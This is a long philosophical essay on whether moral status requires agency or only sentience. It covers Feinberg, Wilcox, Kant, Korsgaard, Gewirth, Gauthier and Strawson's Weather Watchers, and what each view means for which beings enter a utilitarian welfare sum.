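# Does moral worth require agency? The arguments and their consequences for utilitarian sums

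## What do moral worth, agency and sentience mean?

Human adults matter for their own sake and stones do not, but moral philosophers disagree about insects, early fetuses and machines that might one day think. Many hold that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is what counts. Others emphasize agency, the capacity to act on goals, and some of them hold that a being that cannot act does not matter for its own sake, whatever it feels.

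The dispute matters for utilitarianism, the family of theories on which the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, because a utilitarian has to know whose welfare to add up. If feeling is enough, someone might cheaply make minds that do nothing but feel, in such numbers that their pleasures and pains outweigh everyone else's. Requiring agency seems to exclude such minds from the sum. Whether it does, and with what drawbacks, depends a good deal on the meanings of "agency" and "moral worth", which philosophers use in several ways.

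### Moral patients and moral agents

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Such an entity is called a moral patient. A car is not a moral patient, so someone who smashes a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, not the car. Kant took a similar view of animals. He thought people should avoid cruelty to them because it may harden people in their dealings with other humans. On this view a dog has no moral status, because every reason for treating it well is about somebody else. Denying that a being has moral status therefore doesn't by itself permit people to treat it however they like.

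*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) defines a moral agent, roughly, as an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. A newborn infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. It cannot tell right from wrong, has no duties and cannot sensibly be blamed for crying. Yet a person who hurt it for amusement would wrong the infant itself, even if nobody else cared about it. Anyone who says that only moral agents have moral status has to deny this or find a way to include infants. The usual ways of including them have drawbacks. If the potential to develop sophisticated mental capacities is enough for moral status, infants qualify, but so do early fetuses, while people born with severe and permanent cognitive impairments still do not.

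In arguments about which beings count morally, "moral worth" is a looser name for moral status. Elsewhere in ethics, it means how much praise or blame a person deserves for an action. Semler notes that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses it this way.

### Welfare and moral weight

A welfare subject is a being whose life can go better or worse for it, meaning from its own point of view. Wilcox (2020) points out in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status* that cars need oil and daffodils need sunlight, but neither is a welfare subject, because neither has a point of view. Some environmental philosophers disagree about daffodils because they think every living thing has a good of its own. The definition leaves open whether every welfare subject is a moral patient. Pain surely makes a dog's life worse for the dog, but Kant denied that dogs have moral status.

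A being has moral status if it counts morally. Its moral weight is the value of one unit of its welfare compared with one unit of another being's. A low moral weight is easily confused with a small amount of welfare at stake. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan, for different reasons, both think that death is a much smaller loss for most animals than for an ordinary human adult. That gives a rescuer a strong reason to save the human before the rabbit even if a unit of the rabbit's welfare counts just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore warns against inferring a being's moral status from the strength of the reasons for helping it. Similarly, if a honey bee's pleasures and pains span only a fraction of the human range of intensity, that limits the bee's welfare but doesn't determine its moral weight.

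### Four grades of agency

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that causes a change, including acid and weather. Nobody bases moral status on agency in this sense. The senses used in the debate range from one that covers very simple control systems to one that covers only responsible adults.

The simplest kind of agency is goal-directed behaviour. On a permissive definition, a thermostat pursues a goal when it switches the heating on and off to regulate a room's temperature, and so does a chess program when it searches for moves that lead to a win. A minimal agent is the simplest system that counts as pursuing a goal on a given definition, and definitions differ sharply. Some include simple reinforcement-learning programs, which adjust their behaviour to obtain a numerical reward. Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, whose proposal is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's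 entry *Agency*, require a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its own exchanges with them in accord with a goal and sustains itself by metabolism. This definition excludes the thermostat and the chess program but includes a bacterium, even though a bacterium has no mental picture of any goal.

Intentional action requires more. On the standard account, an agent acts intentionally when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way, and "agency", used without qualification, means the capacity for this. On Wilcox's account, a hungry rat has a motivating reason to go one way and not another if it has a mental map of its surroundings, a desire for food and some memory of what led to food before. The map represents where things are and how to get from one place to another, but having such a map doesn't require being able to describe it. A person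 can walk straight to a book in a messy office and yet be unable to direct someone else to it over the telephone. Nor does the rat need to deliberate. A tennis player returning a serve doesn't deliberate either, and people still praise or criticise the shot as a choice she made for good or bad reasons.

Intentional action need not involve bodily movement. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost completely paralysed, can still do sums in her head or try to remember a birthday, so she is an agent. A being with no agency therefore has to be much more passive than a paralysed human.

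Philosophers disagree about how simple a system can be and still have this grade of agency. Donald Davidson thought that beliefs require language, which would exclude the rat. Daniel Dennett held that it is appropriate to attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. By that test a chess program seems to be an intentional agent too, because an opponent can often foresee its moves by supposing that it wants to win. Most defenders of the standard account also require the right internal states, which makes it much less clear whether the program qualifies.

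Autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's motives and direct one's life by those one endorses. Harry Frankfurt's influential account is based on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that the craving did not move her. A rat feels hunger but, as far as anyone knows, has no desires about its hunger. Kant used "autonomy" slightly differently, to mean the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning. Natalie Thomas writes of the "autonomy" of animals, but on Wilcox's reading she means their capacity for intentional action, which is less demanding.

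Moral agency requires a grasp of moral reasons in addition to agency. A witness exercises it when she tells the truth at her own expense because she sees that a lie would wrong the accused. Toddlers act intentionally, but in Semler's view they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness.

### Consciousness and sentience

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences with a valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, such as pain, relief, nausea and delight. Seeing a square is a conscious experience but usually has no valence. In principle, a being could see, hear and think consciously without being sentient, if nothing ever felt good or bad to it. Some writers use the two words interchangeably, which makes this possibility easy to miss.

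Phenomenal consciousness also differs from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, memory and the control of behaviour. A hypothetical functional duplicate of a human being with no inner experience would snatch its hand from a hot stove and scream, but it would feel nothing. It could still use information, so agency and feeling are at least different ideas, even if no real creature turns out to have one without the other.

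Philosophers disagree about which of these properties gives a being moral status. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda *Mind and Value* lists some who favour sentience, others who favour consciousness with or without valence, and others who think that certain desires or forms of agency suffice without consciousness. These views give the same answer for typical human adults, who have all of these properties, but different answers for unusual minds. According to the Global Priorities Institute, it was doubtful that any AI system then in existence had moral standing if consciousness is required, but some might already have had it if a minimal kind of desire is enough.

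### What it could mean to say that agency matters

Someone who says that agency matters morally may have any of these claims in mind:

- Agency is necessary for moral status. Nothing that lacks it is a moral patient, though some agents might fail to be patients too.
- Agency is sufficient for moral status. Every agent is a moral patient, and so, perhaps, are some beings that are not agents.
- Agency is both necessary and sufficient. All agents are moral patients and nothing else is.
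- Agency brings something extra. Moral status comes from another source, typically sentience, and agents then have greater moral weight or additional rights.

All of these views, or close variants of them, have defenders. Wilcox argues that the capacity for intentional action is necessary and sufficient for moral status. Thomas, by his account, bases status on sentience and self-awareness and treats agency as the source of further freedoms that others must respect. Jeff Sebo, in *Agency and Moral Status* (2017), argues that humans and other animals with the same kind of agency have the same kind of moral status, which leaves room for moral patients that are not agents. *Moral agency in other animals* argues that moral agency in particular is sufficient for significant status but "by no means necessary".

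An argument can support one of these claims without supporting another. For example, agents have an interest in making their own choices, which beings that cannot choose lack. That is a fair reason to give agents a right to liberty, but it is no reason to think that a non-agent's pain does not matter morally.

A moral patient that is not an agent would refute the claim that agency is necessary for moral worth, and an agent that is not a moral patient would refute the claim that it is sufficient. Philosophers have imagined minds to fit each case. A passive experiencer has good or bad experiences but cannot act, even in thought. A conscious agent without good or bad feelings perceives the world and pursues goals in it, but finds no experience pleasant or unpleasant. An unconscious agent, as a sophisticated robot might be, pursues goals without any subjective experience.

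If every sentient being must be an agent and every agent must be sentient, then an agency requirement and a sentience requirement would pick out the same beings. Wilcox believes both conditions hold, but he insists that a disagreement remains about which property explains moral status. The disagreement has practical consequences because, he argues, if agency is the explanation, interfering with an animal's choices can wrong it even when the interference benefits it. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Shelly Kagan's book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, attributes to Kagan the premise that moral standing ultimately rests on agency, and rejects it.

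The strength of each claim about agency and moral worth depends on how demanding the definition of agency is. If the definition is undemanding, it is a modest claim that moral worth requires agency, but an extravagant one that agency is enough for moral worth. If the definition is demanding, the reverse is true.

| Grade of agency | If it is necessary for status, it excludes | If it is sufficient for status, it admits |
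|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour | beings that pursue nothing, such as passive experiencers | bacteria, and on loose definitions thermostats and chess programs |
| Intentional action | passive experiencers, and any animals that run on drives without beliefs or desires | rats and toddlers, and unconscious agents if their inner states count as beliefs and desires |
| Autonomy | infants, most animals and some humans with severe cognitive impairments | beings that can reflect on and endorse their motives |
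| Moral agency | toddlers, and anyone else without a grasp of moral reasons | beings that can act from moral reasons |

Choosing a row is not enough, because most of these capacities come in degrees. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that any theory of moral status must justify how much of the chosen property a being needs, as well as the choice of property. A theory can set a threshold and give equal status to everyone above it, or it can use a scale on which more of the capacity brings more status. The scale has the awkward result that people who reflect or reason better matter more than others.

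### The utilitarian sum

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare over all moral patients. With moral weights included, the formula is

total value = sum of (moral weight × welfare)

or, for *n* beings, V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where w is a being's moral weight and u its welfare, negative if its life is bad for it. Utilitarians who give equal consideration to equal interests set every patient's weight at 1, so that a given amount of suffering counts the same in a human and in a pig.

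The formula requires welfare to be comparable between very different minds. It also needs a scale with a real zero, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The Global Priorities Institute counts locating that point among the unsolved problems of welfare measurement. If everyone has a weight of 1, misplacing the zero by one unit shifts the total by one unit for every being in the population.

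An agency requirement gives every non-agent a weight of zero in the utilitarian sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human adult has a welfare of 10, a rat 2, and a passive experiencer in constant pain −8. If all three have a weight of 1, the total is 10 + 2 − 8 = 4. If moral status requires intentional action, the passive experiencer's weight falls to zero and the total rises to 12. The total rises because the passive experiencer's pain is no longer counted, not because anything outweighs it. If moral status requires autonomy, the rat's weight is also zero and the total is 10.

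The product can also be zero because the being's welfare is zero. Wilcox argues that nothing can be good or bad for a being with no final desires, meaning one that wants nothing for its own sake. On this view, such a being has zero welfare. A critic would then have to dispute the claim that the being cannot suffer, rather than the claim that its suffering does not count.

If agency brings extra weight, the passive experiencer still counts in the sum. With a weight of 3 for the adult and 1 for each of the other two, the total is 30 + 2 − 8 = 24, and the pain still lowers it. The formula cannot represent extra rights. If killing one agent is wrong even when it would save several others, no finite weight on that agent's welfare can express this, because a large enough benefit to everyone else would always outweigh it.

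## Why might only agents matter morally?

Giving a suffering being zero weight in the utilitarian sum needs a justification, and defenders of an agency requirement have offered three different ones. Some argue that a being that wants nothing has nothing at stake. Kant and later rationalists argue from what agents must assume about their own value when they act. Others think of morality as terms of cooperation, which only agents can keep. These arguments rely on different degrees of agency. The mildest excludes beings such as trees, while the harshest also excludes infants and all non-human animals.

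### Interests and desires

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, asked what kinds of being could have rights at all. He compared the caretaker of the Taj Mahal with a trustee who manages money that an owner has left to a dog. The caretaker preserves the building for the people who admire it, because a building has no good of its own. The trustee works for the dog. What the dog has and the building lacks, he thought, is a life of wants and purposes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

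1. A being can have rights only if someone could act on its behalf and it could itself benefit.
2. Nobody can act on behalf of a being that has no interests, and such a being cannot benefit.
3. Interests consist of desires and aims.
4. Desires and aims require at least rudimentary beliefs.
5. So a being without beliefs, desires or aims cannot have rights.

If moral worth requires beliefs, plants don't have it. An animal goes after a berry because the berry looks edible to it, whereas a seedling bends towards the light without any belief about the light. On Feinberg's view, trees need water only as a car needs petrol, and an empty tank is not bad for the car. Nor does the fact that plants flourish show that they have a good of their own, since people may judge flourishing by what they want from the plant. Gardeners, for example, pinch off a bush's dead blooms before they seed so that it will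 flower again, which pleases the gardener but frustrates the bush's own tendency to seed.

Most higher animals pass the test. Patients with irreversible brain damage and no awareness fail it, and he says people with incurable catatonic schizophrenia do too. Inferring this from their stillness is risky, since people who recover from catatonia sometimes report that they were aware and frightened throughout.

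One reason to think that interests consist of wants rather than feelings comes from Feinberg's case of a man about whom somebody spreads lies in a distant part of the country. The man never finds out, loses no money and suffers no embarrassment, yet he seems worse off, because he wanted a good name. If so, there is more to a person's interests than how things feel. But the case shows only that a frustrated want can be enough for harm, not that harm requires one, so it leaves open whether a being that feels pain but wants nothing can be harmed. Sagoff's *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* quotes Peter Singer, who holds that a being must have subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain, to have interests in the full sense. Singer and Feinberg agree that dogs have interests and trees do not, so ordinary cases cannot decide between their views.

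Feinberg is unsure about newborns. He suspects that in their first hours they lack the mental equipment for wants, but he allows that their capacity for pain may be enough to give them an interest and a right. If pain is enough in a newborn, it is hard to see why it would not be enough in a being that never acquires wants. Feinberg also defends protecting newborns by appealing to the interests they will soon have, but that argument does not cover a being that will never want anything.

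His conclusion is also weaker than an agency requirement. It concerns rights, and there may be moral reasons to help a being that has no rights. And it requires only that a being want things, whereas an agent must also act on what it wants.

### Wilcox's argument from final desires

Wilcox goes further on both counts. His argument that agency is necessary for moral status has three premises:

1. Only beings with morally significant interests have moral status.
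2. Only beings with at least one final desire have morally significant interests.
3. Only agents have final desires.
4. So only agents have moral status.

He uses "morally significant interest" to mean an interest whose satisfaction is good for its possessor for no further reason. To support the second premise, he imagines receiving a chocolate cake when he has no desire for cake, for anything about cake, or for anything he could get by having one. The gift leaves him no better off. He allows that something can be good for a person who doesn't already want it, as giving up smoking can be for a smoker who has no wish to stop. But he thinks giving up smoking couldn't be good for a being with no desires at all.

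The cake example is a weak test, because an unwanted cake causes no feelings either way. The hard case is pain in a being that has no wants for the pain to frustrate. Wilcox denies that this case can arise, which requires a theory of what pleasure and pain are.

On an attitudinal theory, an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants it for its own sake. Someone who wants the taste of a cherry for itself gets pleasure from having that wish granted, but a grower who tastes one only to find out whether the crop is ripe does not. On this theory, unpleasant feelings arise when something a person wants for its own sake is denied or delayed. The main alternative is a felt-quality theory, on which pleasantness belongs to the feeling itself and people want pleasant experiences because they are pleasant.

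The attitudinal theory does most of the work in what Wilcox calls the Co-Extension Thesis, the claim that all sentient beings are agents and all agents are sentient. He argues from sentience to agency like this:

1. A sentient being has feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant to it.
2. Such feelings come from the satisfaction or frustration of final desires.
3. So every sentient being has desires.
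4. A desire is always a desire for something, so a being with desires can represent things, and some of its representations can do the job of beliefs.
5. A desire and a belief-like state together form a motivating reason.
6. A being that responds appropriately to its motivating reasons acts intentionally, so it is an agent.

His case for belief-like states relies on mental maps like the rat's, which researchers also attribute to cats, birds, turtles and fish. Responding to reasons does not require deliberation, but the reasons have to explain the behaviour. If a lucky series of muscle spasms steered a driver's car to the beach, nothing in her mind would explain the journey, so she would not have acted.

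The argument from agency to sentience is shorter:

1. An agent can act on motivating reasons, and these include desires.
2. A desire for a means motivates only someone who also has a desire for an end. Wanting to open the fridge moves nobody who has no use for anything inside.
3. So every agent has at least one final desire.
4. Satisfying a final desire produces a pleasant feeling.
5. So every agent is sentient.

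This applies even to an agent without a body or senses. Wilcox says that if a disembodied mind wanted to solve arithmetic problems for their own sake, it would enjoy solving them, and that this enjoyment would be enough to make it sentient.

Both derivations have a doubtful step. In the first, a creature whose only desire is for an ache to stop has to represent the ache, but not anything it could do about it. Maps in fish and turtles are good evidence about animals that have to find food, but they do not show that every possible sufferer has such a map. Wilcox mentions the philosopher Galen Strawson's "Weather Watchers", imaginary beings whose desires cannot move them to act, and replies that sentient beings always seem to have some motivating desires too, such as those for food, water and bodily safety. That may be true of every animal on Earth, but the thesis is that sentience guarantees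 agency, and a pattern among evolved creatures does not establish that.

The second premise draws on the attitudinal theory, on which pleasure comes only from satisfied final desires. It doesn't follow that every satisfied final desire brings pleasure. A woman may want her grandchildren to do well after her death, for its own sake, but she will feel nothing if they do. The premise also assumes that all agents have experiences, which a critic who believes in unconscious agents would deny.

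Wilcox says that the thesis might survive even if attitudinal theories fail, because any plausible theory must explain why pleasure and desire are so closely related. But a felt-quality theorist can explain this by saying that pleasant experiences usually cause creatures to want more of them. On this view the relation isn't necessary, so a mind could in principle be in agony without wanting anything.

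If the attitudinal theory is right, though, a passive experiencer in pain has a frustrated final desire, and that desire is morally significant by Wilcox's own account of interests. So if such a being could exist, it would be a counterexample to his claim that only agents have final desires, and his remaining premises would give no reason to ignore it.

### Is this a sentience view under another name?

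If agents and sentient beings are the same class, one might suspect that agency seems to matter morally only because sentience does. Wilcox replies that he bases his claim that only agents have interests on final desires, which he regards as part of being an agent, rather than inferring it from the claim that only sentient beings have interests. He adds that sentience cannot explain why well-meant interference is wrong. He thinks even an agent that cannot reflect on its motives has a limited claim to choose for itself, as with a human adult whose intellectual disability prevents her from seeing the full effects of her actions.

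The reply only half succeeds. It shows that the argument need not rely on sentience, but the argument need not rely on action either, because it depends only on desires. If a being with a final desire lost its ability to act, Wilcox's reasons for thinking that it has something at stake would still apply. The point about liberty is a good one, but it concerns what agents are entitled to, and one can accept it while also counting non-agents.

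The two philosophers whose views are closest to his took roughly that position. Natalie Thomas argued in 2016 that the freedoms she bases on agency are part of an animal's well-being, so people owe the animal those freedoms directly. Jeff Sebo argued in 2017 that, on certain assumptions, animal agents have rights to life, liberty and property. As Wilcox reads them, neither made agency a condition of moral status, so neither argument excludes anyone from the utilitarian sum.

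In his doctoral thesis, *The Agency Account of Moral Status*, Wilcox (2017) requires intentional action for moral status, but not deliberation or language. This excludes plants, stones and any animals that feel nothing. He claims that everyone who meets the requirement has equal moral status and is entitled not to be hurt, killed or confined by other people, unless a stronger duty conflicts. Newborns qualify if they can feel pain, but only because Wilcox counts them as agents on that ground, and a cry is weak evidence of agency.

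Some will object that a creature like the rat is not really an agent, because it can only do what its strongest motive makes it do. Wilcox answers with an argument from Mark Rowlands, a philosopher who writes on animal minds. If people control their motives by stepping back and endorsing or rejecting them, something must give them control over the endorsing. If that is a further act of reflection, the same problem arises again, and so on without end. If endorsing is simply something people control, it is unclear why acting on an ordinary motive couldn't simply be controlled as well. This is a fair reply to the claim that reflection creates freedom, but reflection might matter morally for some other reason, as Kant thought.

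### Rational agency: Kant and Korsgaard

Kant, in *Groundwork*, divides the world into persons and things. Rational beings are persons and exist as ends in themselves, so nobody may use them merely as means. Beings without reason are things and have only relative value. The contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures* (2004) what he thought reason adds. A cat that sees a mouse scurry sees it as something to chase, but is not aware of the principle on which it is acting. A person who thinks of getting money by a false promise can notice that this is her plan and ask whether it is a good one. Kant's test is whether everyone in need could act on the plan. If they did, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would fail. A person who rejects the plan for that reason has in effect made a law for herself and every other rational being, which Kant calls having a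 legislative will.

Jonathan Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, sets out the argument for the value of rational beings, as Korsgaard interprets it, in steps close to these:

1. Nobody can rationally decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Nobody can take her ends to be good without supposing that she, as a rational agent, makes them good by choosing them.
3. A being that makes things good by choosing them has fundamental value.
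4. Nobody can claim this value for herself as a rational agent and deny it to other rational agents.
5. So every rational agent must regard all rational agents as having fundamental value.

Birch doubts the first step, because a person can decide that eating a cake would be bad, eat it anyway, and be no less rational for it. He also notes that the conclusion is a conditional, so someone who doesn't value every rational being might admit that he isn't rational in this demanding sense.

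Even if the argument works, it shows only that all rational beings matter. Kant had a separate argument that nothing else does, or at least that people owe duties to nothing else. In Korsgaard's account it comes to this:

1. A duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that individual's will.
2. Only a will that can take part in making moral laws can impose such a constraint.
3. Only rational beings have wills of that kind.
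4. So people owe duties only to rational beings.

Kant applied this to a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work. The man fails in no duty to the dog, Kant said, "for the dog cannot judge" (quoted in Levine, *Korsgaard on animals and ethics*). Kant still condemned the shooting, along with killing animals for sport and working them beyond their strength, because he thought such treatment hardens people towards each other. Birch objects that this makes the duty depend on a person's psychology. Someone with no capacity for empathy has none to lose, so on Kant's account he could torture a dog without violating any duty.

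The agency this argument requires is autonomy, so it seems to exclude infants and people with severe dementia as well as animals. Korsgaard (2022) resists this in *Précis of fellow creatures*, arguing that infancy is a stage in the life of a rational being, not a separate kind of being, and that a person with dementia is a rational being who cannot function as such a being should. Even if this defends infants, it doesn't apply to a mind designed only to feel, because that mind is neither at an early stage of becoming a reasoner nor a damaged version of one.

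Korsgaard's main disagreement with Kant is about animals. She accepts that only rational beings can make moral laws, but denies that the laws can protect only those who make them. A law against murder protects foreigners who had no vote on it. She then argues that rational agents have already committed themselves to a law that protects animals:

1. When people decide what to pursue, they treat much of what is naturally good for them, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, as worth pursuing.
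2. These things are good for them as creatures that experience and pursue their own good, and not only as reasoners.
3. In pursuing them, therefore, people treat the good of such a creature as a source of claims on everyone.
4. The other animals are creatures of this sort too.
5. So people must treat the other animals as ends in themselves.

Birch thinks an orthodox Kantian could resist the argument. Most people value their animal nature, but the argument needs the stronger claim that nobody could act rationally without valuing it. Food, comfort and freedom from pain also help people reason, because a starving or terrified person cannot think clearly. Sex for pleasure doesn't help in this way, but plenty of rational people, including Kant, have seen no good in it. A being that valued only its own reason might be unappealing, but it could still act rationally.

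An example that Korsgaard takes from Allan Gibbard is harder to handle in this way. Imagine that you are about to lose your reason permanently and can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. Few people could honestly say that it makes no difference. The torture cannot be bad because it threatens your reason, since you will already have lost it. A strict Kantian could still reply that dreading the torture is a fact about human beings, not a condition of rational action. That reply is consistent, but it takes away a good deal of the argument's appeal, since the argument was supposed to start from something that every chooser recognises in herself.

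It is unclear how much agency Korsgaard's revised view requires. In her later summary, she says that all sentient beings have moral standing simply because things can be good or bad for them. That seems to include beings that have experiences but cannot act. Yet she explains how sentient beings came to exist by saying that animals evolved to take what keeps them functioning as the aim of their actions, and in the 2004 lecture she repeatedly describes them as creatures that "experience and pursue" their good. A being that experienced its good but could not pursue it would meet only half of that description. Wilcox reads her as grounding moral status in natural goods, not in agency. Korsgaard admits she is tempted to include plants and even machines, though she doesn't insist on it. She rejects adding goods across different creatures, even when they all have moral standing.

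### Gewirth and the claims every agent must make

Alan Gewirth hoped to reach rights for all agents from a thinner starting point. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he asked only what someone who acts for a purpose must accept on pain of contradicting herself:

1. An agent who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good, at least in the sense of being worth acting for.
2. She cannot act successfully for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
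3. So she must regard her own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So she must hold that other people ought not to take them away, which is to claim a right to them.
5. Her ground for the claim is simply that she is an agent with purposes to pursue.
6. So she must accept that every such agent has the same right.

"Well-being" here doesn't mean happiness. It means the abilities and conditions that action depends on, starting with life, health and a minimum of security.

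The fourth step is the most criticised. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that people often need things to which they have no right, because rights presuppose social rules that not every society has had. Bernard Williams pointed out that an agent who wants others to leave him alone need not say that they ought to. He can recognise that they have purposes of their own, expect them to interfere, and prepare to resist. If either is right, an agent can refuse the claim without contradicting herself, and the derivation fails before it extends to anyone else.

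Gewirth's agents must be able to think about their purposes and make claims based on them, which rats and toddlers cannot do. He dealt with such cases through a principle of proportionality. When a right depends on a property that comes in degrees, a being has the right to the degree that it has the property. Children and people with severe intellectual disabilities therefore have these rights in proportion to how close they come to full agency, and so do animals, though to a smaller degree. A small child, for instance, has a right to protection and care but no right to cross a busy road alone. Rights stop increasing once a being reaches full agency, so a brilliant planner has no greater rights than any other full agent.

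It is not clear that the derivation permits proportional rights. It starts from what an agent must claim for herself, so it cannot start from a being that is unable to make the claim. Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson, who accept the derivation, reject proportional rights and argue that people should be cautious with beings that show some signs of agency, because they might be agents. Proportional rights would not help a passive experiencer anyway, since it has no agency.

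A more serious problem for an agency requirement is that the last step is only that every agent has rights, which leaves open whether anything else has them. Gewirth regarded his principle as the supreme principle of morality, but someone could accept it and still think there are other reasons, which it neither supplies nor excludes, to relieve a non-agent's pain. To rule those out, he would need the further premise that a moral demand can bind an agent only if she would contradict herself by rejecting it. People who already believe that suffering matters have no reason to accept that premise.

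### Reciprocity and trade

The remaining argument gives up on finding value in agents as such and looks at what they can do for one another:

1. Moral duties are terms that self-interested beings could rationally accept because everyone who keeps them benefits.
2. A being can be a party to such terms only if it has something to offer and can keep its side on condition that others keep theirs.
3. Only agents can do this.
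4. So people owe duties only to agents.

David Gauthier gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He asked why a self-interested person would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it. Suppose two farmers can help with each other's harvest. In invented figures, each gains 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each farmer gains more by refusing, whether the other helps (4 rather than 3) or doesn't (1 rather than 0), so two farmers who reason this way end up with 1 each.

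Gauthier argued that it is rational to acquire a different disposition, which is to cooperate only with those one expects to cooperate. If a farmer with this disposition has a probability *p* of choosing a partner who really will help, she can expect to gain 3*p*, which is more than 1 whenever *p* is greater than one third. People who can read each other moderately well therefore do better by being trustworthy, provided that others can see it.

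If a passive experiencer replaces one farmer, it has no help to offer or threaten to withhold. Whatever the other farmer spends on it is a pure loss to her, so she has no reason to accept any terms. Gauthier therefore held that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital impairments fall outside a morality of mutual advantage.

Young children pose another problem for the contract view. Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* explains that, on this view, nobody has duties to young children because they cannot sign the contract. They are protected only because their parents, who can sign, are fond of them. On this view, someone who mistreats a child wrongs the parents, and an unloved orphan has no claim on anyone.

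Feinberg pointed out that lawyers already claim rights for children who don't understand what a right is, and he thought a human representative could do the same for an animal. This is a good answer to anyone who denies rights to animals because they cannot speak up in court. But a guardian who bargains on a child's behalf still can't give the child anything to trade.

It is hard to say how much agency reciprocity requires. A party to an explicit agreement must understand conditions and look ahead, which rules out infants and most, perhaps all, animals. But some animals do return favours. For example, vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates, and are more likely to do so for bats that have fed them before. If keeping terms only means behaving like this, reciprocity may require less than intentional action.

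But even full autonomy is not enough on this view. In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among human beings but were too weak to ever make their resentment felt. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply. The creatures are agents in every sense that Kant cared about. Yet if duties depend on mutual advantage, people owe them nothing, because people can take what they want from them without bargaining. So the argument makes bargaining power matter more than agency, and it would release the strong from their duties to any group of agents that became weak enough.

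Contract theories in the style of John Rawls avoid this result. Their parties choose rules without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in society, so each has a reason to protect the weak in case she turns out to be one of them. But they know they will be rational agents, so they have no need to protect anyone else. Mark Rowlands has argued that the parties should not know this either, since nobody earns rationality any more than talent. Parties who might turn out to be animals would then choose rules that protect animals. The same device would protect passive experiencers if the parties might turn out to be passive experiencers. Whether non-agents count therefore depends on what the theorist lets the parties know, so the contract itself gives no independent reason to exclude them.

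On forums such as LessWrong, where many contributors come from decision theory and computing, people sometimes put the argument in terms of trade. An agent benefits from giving weight to the preferences of anyone who might later return the favour or retaliate. Some extend this to parties that can never communicate, arguing that each may be able to predict how the other reasons and so choose to cooperate. A being that makes no choices gives others nothing to predict, so this version also provides no reason to count its preferences.

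Trade is a reason to treat a partner well, but it doesn't give the partner moral status. A merchant may keep his agreements with a customer whose welfare he doesn't care about. Trade also doesn't reliably exclude non-agents, because agents bargain over whatever they care about, and some care a great deal about animals, infants and other beings that cannot bargain for themselves. An agent who wants to prevent suffering in passive minds can offer her partners something in return for sparing those minds. Her partners then have the same self-interested reason to spare them as to honour any other part of the deal.

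## Can a being that feels but cannot act matter morally?

Wilcox's case for an agency requirement depends on the claim that a being cannot want anything for its own sake unless it can act. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson described imaginary creatures, the Weather Watchers, that seem to want things without being able to act. They live rooted to the ground of their planet and care a great deal about the weather. They see clouds, believe a storm is coming, hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains. But they have nothing to move with and no disposition to behave in any way. Nothing in a Weather Watcher's make-up would produce movement even if every obstacle were removed, so it differs from a paralysed person who tries to stand up and fails.

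### Wanting the sun to come out

Strawson was attacking the theory that wanting something means, roughly, being disposed to act to get it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held theory of desire. On this theory, someone can crave a mango without trying to get one, perhaps because there are none in the house and she can't face going to the shop, but she must be disposed to take one in easier circumstances. The Weather Watchers have no such disposition towards sunshine. Strawson's own view is that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the story defeats the action-based theory but finds little argument in Strawson for his alternative.

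Only the negative half matters for the agency requirement. A Weather Watcher meets most of the steps in Wilcox's argument from feeling to agency, since it has feelings, desires and beliefs. But its wish for sun and its belief about the clouds never combine into a reason that could move it, so the step from having desires to being an agent fails. The example doesn't challenge Wilcox's account of interests, and even relies on it. If sunshine is good in itself for a Weather Watcher, then by Wilcox's standard the Weather Watcher has a morally significant interest.

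A defender of the action-based theory can say that the disposition to act is there but blocked. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break when dropped, and perhaps a Weather Watcher would pull a lever to clear the sky if it had arms. But the packed glass is fragile because of how it is made. A Weather Watcher would need arms, nerves to drive them and some link from its wishes to those nerves. Adding all that would create a different creature, and if such additions were allowed, almost anything would count as disposed to do almost anything.

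*Whimsical Desires* examines whether ordinary people have desires without dispositions to act. The paper rejects bereavement as an example because such longing does dispose people to act, though only in ways that don't help to fulfil it. A widow who wants her husband back can't bring him back, but she may go on laying his place at the table. Whims are better candidates. A person can idly wish that the moon had stripes and feel no inclination to do anything about it, and the paper defends the view that such wishes are full desires. But a striped moon matters very little to anyone. A critic of the agency requirement needs a desire that is idle but important to the one who has it, and the Weather Watchers are still the better case of that.

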